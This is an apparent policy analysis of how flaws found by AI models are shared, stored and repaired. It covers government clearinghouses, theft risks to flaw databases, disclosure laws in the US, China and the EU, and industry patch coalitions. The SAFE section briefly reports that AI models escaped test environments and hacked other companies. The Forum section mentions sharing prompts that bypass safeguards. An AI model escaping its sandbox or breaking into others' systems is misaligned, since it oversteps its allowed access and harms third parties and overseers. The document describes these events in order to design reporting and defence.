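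The government has since taken on parts of the coordinator's job. CISA (2025) published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, CAISI tests models, and the executive order of June 2026 set up early government access to some models. Gold Eagle handles the flaws that models find. None of these seems to do the whole job, which is to take capability reports from any finder and pass each one to an agency responsible for acting on it. Project Glasswing is the closest match to the hacking example, but Anthropic chose the defenders itself.

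### A fusion centre for secret information

Some of what developers need to know is classified. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to misuse an AI model, while its developer sees only odd requests from an unfamiliar account. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a permanent "AI Threat Fusion Center" to combine the two kinds of information. Hersman, a researcher at the institute GovAI and former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote it a month after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days. In her account, the government and Anthropic had no agreed procedure or shared set of facts.

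Companies would send the centre patterns of suspicious use, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about their models' capabilities, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The agencies would send back intelligence so developers could base their tests and filters on real threats. Government and companies would govern the centre jointly. Hersman takes the National Counterterrorism Center as a model because it brings the agencies' analysts together under written rules on oversight and on information about Americans.

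She urges "filling gaps, not overall centralization", so the centre would not absorb other bodies. It would start with biological risks because cyber threats already have better-developed channels, at least for unclassified information. For cybersecurity, her argument therefore supports adding a narrow secret channel alongside the ISACs.

Security clearances would limit that channel's usefulness. They take a long time to get, and Hersman expects only a small group of US citizens to hold them, so many of the engineers who build a model's safeguards could not read the intelligence meant to improve those safeguards. Her remedy is to add a "tear line" to secret reports, with a version below it that people with less clearance may read. That version has to leave out any detail that would reveal the source, and this can be the detail an engineer most needs.

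Hersman would also bar regulators and police from using the shared data to punish a company, and would give companies legal protection for taking part in good faith. This may not reassure them, because a government that learns from a developer's report that a model is dangerous may still order its withdrawal as a safety measure, and the developer could lose far more from that than from a fine. Unless these rules specify what happens in that case, companies may hold back the reports the centre most needs.

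She also identifies export controls as a legal barrier, which the Internet Governance Project's argument about antitrust does not address. These controls cover some weapons-related information, so a laboratory that shares such findings with the wrong recipient risks civil and criminal penalties, and staying silent is safer. The barrier mainly affects biological, chemical and nuclear findings, and removing it may require a change in the law.

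### Sharing among laboratories and users

Laboratories can also warn each other without going through a government body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attacks on them and capabilities of concern. If one member finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards, the others can try it on their own models the same day. Hersman lists the Forum among the bodies that can alert the authorities to AI risks by sharing information voluntarily.

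A small group of companies with similar problems can work quickly, much as an ISAC does. But outsiders have little evidence of how often members share findings that embarrass them. The Forum also does not include the Chinese laboratories that develop the best open-weight models.

Companies that use AI have proposed an exchange of their own. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The draft followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. One of the victims, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, helped write the draft.

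Members would report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there. They would also report certain near misses, which reveal weaknesses before they cause harm. A company could not excuse an incident on the grounds that its agent mistook a live system for a simulation. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would warn the affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate and describe its repairs within 90. It would also keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the credentials the agent used.

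SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. They could also publish tests and detection rules. No single vendor would control the exchange, and government agencies could attend only as observers. This is a modest form of central pooling, since the exchange could not order anyone to make changes.

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots send NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before using the reports. The aviation regulator also encourages reporting by generally waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. SAFE has no equivalent, and Axios notes that it offers no formal safe harbour. Confidentiality also protects a pilot better than it would protect an AI company, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few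 companies whose agents could have caused a particular incident.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. If companies do report their own agents' break-ins without legal protection, that will be better evidence that the 2015 Act is not needed than anything in the record of AIS. In September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out when the draft appeared that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, so SAFE would not have obliged either company to report the incidents that prompted it.

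## Holding unfixed flaws in one place

A thief who stole reports of unfixed flaws could use them to break into other people's machines, and the owners would have no patch to install, whereas stealing SAFE's incident reports would mostly embarrass the companies that wrote them. The organisation holding the flaw reports could also use them to break into machines. Intelligence agencies value such flaws, and a government that collects them for repair usually also employs people who want some of them left unfixed.

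### How large the store becomes

The average number of unfixed flaws in a store equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays unfixed. If a clearinghouse takes in 500 real flaws a day and each takes 60 days to repair, it holds an average of 500 × 60 = 30,000 unfixed flaws. This rule, called Little's law, applies only if repairs keep pace with arrivals; otherwise, the number of unfixed flaws keeps growing.

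The inputs are invented, but one private company, Anthropic, may already hold about that many flaws. In early November, outside firms had yet to examine 31,590 of the candidates its models had flagged. If 94% of those were real, the same share as among the examined candidates, there would be almost 30,000 flaws. The true number could be much lower, because the firms may have examined the most promising candidates first.

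Delays at the centre increase the number of unfixed flaws it holds. If the centre takes 30 days to pass each report to the vendor, and the vendor then takes its usual 60 days to fix the flaw, the centre will hold 45,000 unfixed flaws.

A thief's gain also depends on how long the stolen flaws stay open. If every open flaw has the same chance of being fixed each day, the average stolen flaw stays open for another 60 days, so 30,000 of them give the thief 1.8 million flaw-days. If repairs take an average of 30 days instead, the thief gets 15,000 flaws that stay open for another 30 days on average, or 450,000 flaw-days. Halving the repair time therefore cuts the thief's gain by three quarters.

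A thief who goes unnoticed can also read new reports as they arrive. After a year inside the 60-day store, the thief would have seen the 30,000 flaws held at the start plus 500 new ones a day, or 212,500 in total.

### Whether splitting the store helps

Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of emptying any given store of unfixed flaws in a year. On average, a single store of 30,000 flaws loses 600 a year, and ten stores of 3,000 lose 60 each, for the same total. Splitting the store reduces the largest possible single theft from 30,000 flaws to 3,000, but raises the chance of at least one theft in a year from 2% to 18%.

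The average loss does change if the odds of a break-in depend on the size of the store. A large store can afford better security but attracts more skilled attackers. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris asked why anyone would hack a thousand projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". If better security cuts the large store's annual risk to 1% while the small ones face 4%, the large store loses 300 flaws a year on average and the small ones lose 1,200 in total. If the extra attention from attackers raises the large store's risk to 6% while the small ones face 2%, it loses 1,800 and they lose 600. Nobody has the data to tell which case is more realistic.

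The harm per stolen flaw may also depend on how many are stolen. A criminal gang with five programmers could not have used 30,000 flaws before vendors fixed most of them, so each additional flaw used to be worth less to a thief. AI tools that write exploits unattended make this less of a limit. Vendors that could rush out 3,000 patches in a week also might not manage 30,000. A very large theft therefore probably does more harm per flaw than a small one, which favours splitting the collection of unfixed flaws.

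Splitting reports across several stores works only if a breach of one doesn't expose the others. If all ten run the same software, one exploit may expose them all. Many open-source projects keep their private reports on the same few commercial services, such as GitHub and HackerOne, so disclosure that looks decentralised can still depend on a few stores. In 2022 HackerOne dismissed an employee who had read customers' reports and resubmitted the flaws elsewhere to collect bounties.

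A clearinghouse also adds another copy of the report for thieves to target, because the vendor still needs its own copy to fix the flaw. The added risk can still be worth taking if the centre saves enough time. In the earlier example, a centre that saved 30 days and added 10 cut the life of a secret flaw from 90 days to 70. If attackers have a 15% chance of finding the flaw in a year, a break-in risk of about 4.5% a year at the centre would cancel that gain. If attackers are ten times faster, the break-in risk would have to be about 37% a year to cancel it. The faster attackers find flaws themselves, the less a theft adds to the risk and the more speed matters. However, this comparison treats each flaw separately, so it ignores the danger of losing all of them in one break-in.

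### The thefts on record

The best-documented thefts of unfixed flaws all happened at individual vendors. In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that someone had stolen security reports from its bug tracker, Bugzilla, and had probably used them to attack Firefox users (Mozilla, 2015). The tracker was mostly public, but only privileged users could open reports of security flaws. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), one of these users had apparently reused a password on another website, which was then breached. The intruder had had access since at least September 2014, and perhaps since a year earlier.

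According to Mozilla's logs, the intruder opened 185 non-public reports, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed 43 of those flaws before the intruder read about them. Of the other ten, two stayed open for less than a week after the intruder saw them, five for between 7 and 36 days, and the last three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Those three account for at least three quarters of the time during which the intruder could have used a severe flaw. But the only flaw known to have been used in an attack was one of those fixed sooner. Someone used it to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

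Microsoft had suffered a similar theft in early 2013 but kept quiet about it. Five former employees described it to Reuters, whose account appears in Interaksyon's *BACK IN 2013* (2017). A skilled group of hackers, who had also broken into Apple, Facebook and Twitter, reached a database of critical unfixed flaws in Windows and other products, which had little protection beyond a password. Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months. It later cut the database off from the company network and required a second proof of identity for access.

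Microsoft then compared the stolen flaws with later attacks on other organisations. The former employees said that attackers had used some of the same flaws, but that the company concluded the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five thought the study had too little data to reach a conclusion. It relied on automatic crash reports, and a skilled attack usually doesn't crash anything. Reuters knew of only one other theft of this kind, from Mozilla, but the number of known thefts is weak evidence of how common they are, because a victim can keep one secret for more than four years.

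F5, whose BIG-IP equipment directs traffic in many corporate and government networks, lost similar data in 2025. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, hackers working for a foreign state had long-term access to its systems and took part of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about flaws F5 was still fixing. F5 knew of no critical flaws among them and no attacks that used them. It discovered the intrusion on 9 August and told the public on 15 October, after the US Justice Department approved a delay. CISA then gave federal agencies a week to act. It was as worried about the stolen code as about the list of flaws. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning that the hackers could search the code for further zero-days, which AI has since made much easier.

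F5 admits in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that its controls were "strong in some places and not in others". Three large technology companies have failed to protect their own lists of flaws, so leaving the lists with vendors is not a safe alternative to pooling them. These thefts were limited mainly because each company held only its own flaws, whereas one clearinghouse might hold flaws from all three.

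No theft from Gold Eagle has become public. The November intrusion at the Treasury's FinCEN bureau has no known connection with it, and Gold Eagle's disclosure cases run through VINCE, which FinCEN does not operate. FinCEN acknowledged "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems", and Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that investigators had found no evidence of a breach of its databases of bank reports and company owners. But breaches at the CIA and at least two other spy agencies were reported the same week, and hackers had got into several other federal departments during the year. The 2% annual risk in the example above looks optimistic for a government store that foreign intelligence services want to steal from.

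### When the keeper wants the flaw

A government that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor can tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. American agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which in its current form dates from November 2017. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

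Ten bodies sit on the review board:

- the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy
- the CIA
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the White House budget office

The NSA also runs the secretariat, as Inside Privacy notes. An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation, and any other interested agency has five business days to agree or object. If they can't agree, the board votes. Companies have no seat on the board, as Wiley Rein points out in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.

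The agencies consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or operations. They also consider how American companies and relations with other countries would be affected if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

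The likelihood of rediscovery matters more now than in 2017. The board reconsiders a withheld flaw after a year. If attackers have a 15% chance of finding each flaw in a year, most withheld flaws would still be secret at that review. If AI makes attackers ten times faster, they would have found about 80% of withheld flaws by then.

Outsiders can't tell how often the board chooses secrecy, because the number of flaws submitted for review goes to Congress in a classified report. In 2017 the White House promised yearly statistics on the flaws it kept and disclosed, according to Dark Reading. The first public figures came only in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which it had first considered in earlier years. It did not know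 how many of the 39 the vendors had patched.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that loopholes let agencies keep some flaws out of the review, such as those covered by agreements with foreign partners. The process also rests on executive policy, which Andi Wilson of the think tank New America raised as a major concern in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Congress has since required the annual reports, but a president can still rewrite most of the rules.

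EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, illustrates both dangers. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained some of the agency's tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and on 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread through unpatched machines. The attack hit more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (The Washington Times, 2017).

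The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so slow installation was partly to blame. But far fewer machines would have lacked the fix if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier. The government already had an earlier version of the equities process. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey studied other flaws the Shadow Brokers exposed, in products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, and concluded that under the government's own stated policy the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" them.

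For Gold Eagle, it matters whether the vendor already knows of the flaw. If a finder has told the vendor, an intelligence agency that sees the report can exploit the flaw only until the vendor fixes it, perhaps for 60 days. If only the agency knows, it may have years. The exploits in RAND's study lasted 6.9 years on average. The June 2026 order also tells the clearinghouse to find flaws itself. On a plain reading of the 2017 charter, those would count as newly discovered flaws, which the government has to put through the equities process. The Treasury sits on the board that runs that process. The administration does not seem to have said publicly whether it will exempt them.

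### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that sell network products in China to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The report must describe the flaw's technical features and list the affected versions. Companies must report a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, and most flaws take far longer than 48 hours to fix, so the ministry continually receives reports of unfixed flaws. The rules also forbid people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor, so a Chinese researcher may report a flaw in a Microsoft product to Microsoft but not to Gold Eagle.

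There is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence has access to these reports, but weaker evidence that it uses them. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national response centre, CNCERT/CC, whose technical partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped explain a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. Better detection or more investment in hacking could also explain it, and nobody seems to have publicly traced a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack.

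The ministry expects companies to tell it about flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the Log4j flaw, one of the most serious of the decade, to the volunteers who maintained the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly, even though Log4j was not Alibaba's product.

Foreign companies have begun to limit what they send to China. Microsoft gives selected security firms advance notice of flaws so that they can prepare defences. After attacks on SharePoint in July 2025 raised suspicions of a leak from this programme, Microsoft stopped sending sample exploit code to firms in countries that compel them to report flaws to the government. It now sends these firms a written description when it releases the patch.

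### The European reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also makes manufacturers report flaws to the state, but only those that a malicious actor has already exploited. They must report severe security incidents too. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out what a manufacturer must supply at each stage of reporting.

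| Deadline | Required information about the flaw |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | Manufacturer, product, a title, and the member states where the product is available, if known |
| 72 hours | General nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what the manufacturer has done and users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Full description, severity, impact, details of the remedy, and the attacker's identity if known |

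The report goes to ENISA and the national response team in the manufacturer's home country at the same time. That team then passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is sold.

In October 2023 more than fifty security specialists objected to an earlier draft in an open letter. They feared that dozens of governments would soon have a running list of unfixed flaws, which some might use for surveillance or lose to hackers. They also expected the reporting duty to discourage researchers from telling vendors about flaws. They asked the EU to forbid using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, and to start the reporting period only once a remedy was available.

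The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but reduced what the early reports must contain. The receiving team may also delay sending a report to other countries, or not send it at all, if sharing it would create a greater security risk. In exceptional cases, even ENISA gets only part of the 72-hour report. Limiting who receives reports could make leaks much less likely. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a report, sending it to ENISA and all 27 member states would give about a 25% chance of a leak, compared with 2% for ENISA and one national team. ENISA's list of safeguards does not include the ban on intelligence use that the specialists wanted.

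Requiring reports only of exploited flaws also keeps the store small. If manufacturers reported two a day and fixed each in three weeks, it would hold 42. At least one attacker already knows each of these flaws, so a theft would only spread that knowledge to others. But ENISA planned to accept voluntary reports of any flaw once compulsory reporting was running, which could make the store much larger.

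There is little experience to judge the platform by so far. It opened on time, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first trend report, and neither it nor the national teams seem to have released figures on the number of reports or how long they took to share.

### What each safeguard protects against

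SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that when Gold Eagle opened, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. Several safeguards are available, but some that would prevent theft would not restrict how the data's holder uses it.

Collecting less detail protects against both. A centre that holds only the product name, the report date and a contact can still chase a slow vendor or warn users, and its records would be of little help to an attacker. But it can't check whether a flaw is real or recognise a duplicate, which are two of Gold Eagle's main jobs. Hashes like those Anthropic publishes wouldn't reveal duplicates, because two finders will describe the same flaw in different words and the hashes won't match. To check that a flaw is real, the centre could run the finder's test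 program once, record the result and delete the program. A precise written description would still be risky to keep, since AI models can often turn one into an exploit.

Encryption protects a stolen disk or backup, but it would not have stopped Mozilla's intruder, who logged in as a privileged user. A system that decrypts reports for its staff will decrypt them for anyone with a staff member's password. Encryption also does not restrain a keeper that holds the key. If only the finder and the vendor held the keys, neither the centre nor a thief who broke into it could read the reports, but the centre could do little more than deliver them. Mozilla later required a second proof of identity and limited how many reports each person could open, which deals more directly with stolen passwords. But these measures cannot stop an insider who has legitimate access, as HackerOne found.

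Deleting reports quickly helps protect against theft if the centre does it before the flaws are repaired. Deleting them after repair helps little, because most of the flaws are no longer dangerous by then (43 of the 53 severe ones in Mozilla's case). A centre that received 500 flaws a day, passed each to the vendor and deleted the technical details after ten days would hold details of 5,000 flaws at a time instead of 30,000. If it needed the details later, it would have to ask the vendor for them again. An intelligence agency that copied every report on arrival would still have its copies after the centre deleted the originals.

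To restrain the keeper, a law has to control where reports go as well as who collects them. China's reports go to a civilian industry ministry, but a spy service can apparently still get them through a partner organisation. A useful rule for an American clearinghouse would bar it from passing unfixed flaws to anyone for offensive use and would let an outside inspector read the access logs. Separating it completely from the intelligence agencies would have a drawback, since they know a lot about which flaws foreign hackers are using. In Britain, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. None of these arrangements would keep a thief out, but the logs would help investigators work out what a thief had read.

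A duty to tell the vendor at once would limit whoever holds the flaws, even if other rules failed. Nobody could hide a flaw that passes through the clearinghouse from its vendor for five years, as happened with EternalBlue. The government would give up almost nothing on flaws reported by outside finders, who have usually told the vendor already. For flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself, the government would have to give up the choice it now has under the equities process over whether to disclose them.

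## Shared repair of common software

Fixing a reported flaw in open-source software usually takes several groups of people. Finders can search different programs independently, but the steps of a repair have to happen in order. A programmer writes and tests a patch, the maintainer accepts it, and then everyone whose product contains the faulty code has to adopt the corrected version. Since May 2026, banks, technology companies and open-source foundations have set up several schemes to do parts of this work once for everybody.

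### One library's route to the user

Suppose a library that opens image files is at version 5, but a popular web framework still contains version 3. A hospital uses a payroll program that runs on the framework. An AI model finds that a malformed image makes the library write outside the memory set aside for it. Anyone who uploads such an image as a staff photo could take over the hospital's server.

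A programmer writes a patch that rejects the malformed image, then checks that the attack fails and that ordinary images still open. A shared body can help by paying programmers when the maintainer has no time and by letting companies that use the library in different ways contribute their own tests.

The maintainer then has to accept the patch. They may not want a patch even if it stops the attack, perhaps because it slows the library down or clashes with a planned rewrite. A shared body can send one tested patch instead of six competing ones, but the maintainer still decides whether to accept it. Some projects no longer have a maintainer. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes an estimate by Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), that 16% to 40% of open-source projects are abandoned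 or retired but still in use.

Even an accepted patch corrects only version 5. The code in version 3 is different, and its maintainer stopped working on it years ago. Either the framework's developers move to version 5 and adapt their own code, or someone rewrites the patch for version 3, which is called backporting. Sharing can save the most work at this point. Suppose 50 companies still use version 3, and each would need 40 hours to backport the patch and test it. Working separately, they would spend 2,000 hours. If one team backports and tests the patch in 40 hours and each company spends eight hours checking it in its own systems, the total is 440 hours.

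The framework's developers, the payroll company and the hospital then each have to adopt the fix. If each has an 80% chance of doing so within a month of receiving it, the chance that all three do is 51%. A shared body can tell them they have the faulty library and give them a corrected copy, but it can't make them install it.

In 2024, the software company Sonatype found that in 95% of cases where someone used a vulnerable component, a fixed version already existed (cited in InfoQ, 2026). That finding covers known flaws, but newly discovered ones often have no fix. When the Linux Foundation (2026) launched its repair scheme in June, Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, said that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in recent months.

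### Who runs the schemes and who pays

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced the largest scheme, Lightwell, in May. Red Hat described it as a $5 billion commitment backed by more than 20,000 engineers. Companies pay an annual subscription for repaired copies of the libraries they already run, with fixes backported so that they don't have to change versions. IBM (2026) opened the service in July with more than 6,500 repaired components. A more exclusive tier lets customers report a flaw and request a fix for a particular version while the flaw is still secret. IBM admitted only financial firms to that tier at first, and plans to add government, healthcare and telecommunications.

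Chainguard, which sells hardened copies of open-source software, committed $50 million and 100 engineers in early June to protecting such software from AI-powered attacks, according to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026). Later that month it started Athena, a coalition whose founding members include JPMorganChase, BNY and Cloudflare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* says that members submit flaws through an encrypted portal. Chainguard then merges duplicates, works out when each flaw entered the code and whether the newest version still contains it, and builds a repaired copy.

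Many of Athena's findings are flaws that affect only old versions of software. The maintainers fixed them long ago, but nobody requested CVE identifiers, so the scanners companies use to check their software don't flag them. Chainguard calls these silent fixes, and for each one it publishes a patch for the old version and a record that scanners can read.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, runs Akrites, whose members include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers. Anyone who wants help with a flaw must supply a patch as well as a report. Akrites' response team tests the exploit and the patch, merges duplicates with the help of AI, and sets an embargo that follows the project's own policy. Akrites' engineers then take the patch to the maintainer, and Akrites publishes the details once the embargo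 ends and the maintainer accepts the fix.

Francis Perron (2026), who directs the response team, told other open-source developers that the team would not normally pass on a finding until it had a patch ready. This saves the maintainer time, but the team may spend days on a patch that the maintainer would have quickly ruled out. Perron said the team would try to involve maintainers early in developing fixes, which should make that less likely.

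Banks have set up a fourth scheme, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), through the Linux Foundation's financial branch. It backports fixes for known flaws to the old versions of open-source software that banks still run. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot that repaired old versions of four widely used Java frameworks. Three banks received the results through their existing systems. OSERA plans to support each backport for 12 or 24 months, so banks still have to upgrade eventually.

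| Scheme | Who pays | Who gets fixes first | How fixes return to the public project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | Subscribers, with investment from IBM and Red Hat | Customers in the exclusive tier, during the embargo | Red Hat submits them to the project for review |
| Athena | Chainguard, which sells the repaired libraries | Members, 30 days before disclosure | Akrites takes them to the maintainer if the newest version is affected; Chainguard publishes patches for older versions |
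| Akrites | Members, through fees and engineers, with seed money from a Linux Foundation fund | Its response team and the project's maintainers | Its engineers submit them to the maintainer |
| OSERA | Member banks, according to the software they depend on | Member banks, through a private repository | OSERA works with Akrites, or keeps a public copy of its own if the project can't take the fix |

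Much less of the money goes directly to maintainers. Security Point Break (2026) reports that seven technology companies and AI laboratories gave $12.5 million in March for security tools that maintainers can use, one four-hundredth of the $5 billion IBM and Red Hat announced. The comparison is rough, because the larger sum supports a commercial service and Red Hat's engineers also contribute to public projects. But Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free*, a joint statement by open-source foundations, warned in 2025 that most maintainers of critical projects got little or no lasting support. When a bank buys a repaired library from Lightwell, the library's author may not get any more time to review patches.

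### How far the fixes have got

By mid-September, Athena had taken in more than 40,000 findings from over 500 projects and produced more than 2,000 patches, according to Chainguard's own report, carried by The Hacker News as *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Chainguard maintains that the bottleneck is responsible disclosure and was never writing fixes. A ratio of about one patch for every 20 findings does not obviously support this, but it isn't a repair rate, because some findings are duplicates and one patch can correct several flaws.

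Disclosure has been slow. In July, Chainguard wrote in *Expanding Athena* that fixes would probably start going to maintainers that month. The first batch came on 28 September and contained about 50 silent fixes, which Chainguard had chosen for their low risk. The dangerous flaws go through Akrites under embargo. Chainguard estimates that even a well-run disclosure effort might reach only half of the projects, because many maintainers have moved on or don't answer.

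Akrites was still testing its own software in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* reports that the project had already received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. Robinson expected the finished system to produce "dozens to hundreds of new patches a day". At 100 a day, maintainers would have 36,500 patches a year to review, so the backlog could shift from finding fixes to approving them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which found that Anthropic had missed its own disclosure deadlines, said that launching such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosure at scale, and that the public record would show whether it worked.

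### Paying members and everyone else

Athena's members can install a repaired library during a month when other users don't know they need one. The Eclipse Foundation, a Brussels-based host of open-source projects, has a similar complaint about Akrites. *We All Depend on Open Source* objects that member organisations will learn of flaws confidentially before fixes are public, probably under American jurisdiction. The foundation would prefer several linked bodies on neutral ground.

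The harm to outsiders depends on whether the members' head start delays the public fix. If the maintainer needs those 30 days anyway, outsiders lose little. If the patch is ready and the scheme holds it back, outsiders stay exposed for an extra month. If attackers find flaws ten times faster than the 2017 rediscovery studies suggest, they have about a one in eight chance of finding a given flaw during that month. A head start also lets more people compare the repaired version with the old one. The Akrites coalition warns in its founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that every extra party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely.

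Chainguard responds that a small hospital or rural water plant could not patch in time even if it had the fix, so Athena protects such places through partners, including Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for much of the internet. These partners learn about flaws early and block attempts to exploit them. In the example of the image library, a filter could discard the malformed staff photo before it reached the hospital's server. Each partner tells Chainguard which software it can protect, against what kinds of flaw, and how much notice it needs. Chainguard's staff check these claims and tell the partner only about the flaws that match. Partners get more technical detail than ordinary members.

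These filters will help many organisations that have never heard of Athena, but Chainguard's claim that "everyone stays protected" is too strong. A network filter protects the hospital only if its traffic passes through a partner. Attackers can reach 86% of Athena's findings over a network, but they would have to exploit the rest some other way, such as through a file on a memory stick. An attacker may also find a malformed image that the filter doesn't detect, whereas a correct patch removes the mistake.

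A better defence of the head start is that it discourages free-riding, because early access gives companies a reason to contribute. The public project still gets the fix later. A scheme could keep that incentive and limit the harm by ending the head start as soon as the maintainer is ready to publish or anyone sees an attack.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that these flaws should be kept secret at all, because if one language model can find a flaw, others can too, and an embargo may only delay the fix. A developer replied that this is true of the easy flaws, but that finding the rest takes someone who knows the project and can guide the model carefully. The schemes could settle this for each flaw by having a few public models search the same code. If a cheap model finds the flaw without help, a long embargo protects very little.

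### What automated repair has achieved

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. A patch counted if it stopped the attack and the program still passed its tests.

Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A patch that passes a set of tests may still not satisfy a maintainer, who has to understand the new code and look after it for years. The results also predate the much stronger models of 2026. Robinson told Poireault that OpenSSF would probably offer the teams' systems to maintainers,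 who could then search their own code before an outsider sends them a report.

The cost supports Chainguard's view that writing patches is no longer the main obstacle. In early November, maintainers had yet to patch about 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At $152 each, drafting patches for all of them would cost about $680,000. A competition task is not the same as one flaw, but even at ten times the price, the total would be less than the $12.5 million technology companies gave in March. But money for computing can't replace the maintainer's judgement or ensure that the hospital installs the patch.

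A mathematical proof could make part of that judgement easier. Tests show that a program behaves correctly on the inputs somebody tried, while formal verification proves that it has a stated property for every input the proof covers, with a separate program checking each step. This used to be extremely slow, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took experts 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could complete their proofs.

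One of the proved properties would rule out the flaw in the imaginary image library. Under this property, a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof applies only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, so it doesn't cover mistakes that appear only when several tasks run at once. It also wouldn't reveal that a payroll program shows salaries to the wrong person, because that is not a memory error. When the maintainer changes the code, someone has to check that the proof still holds.

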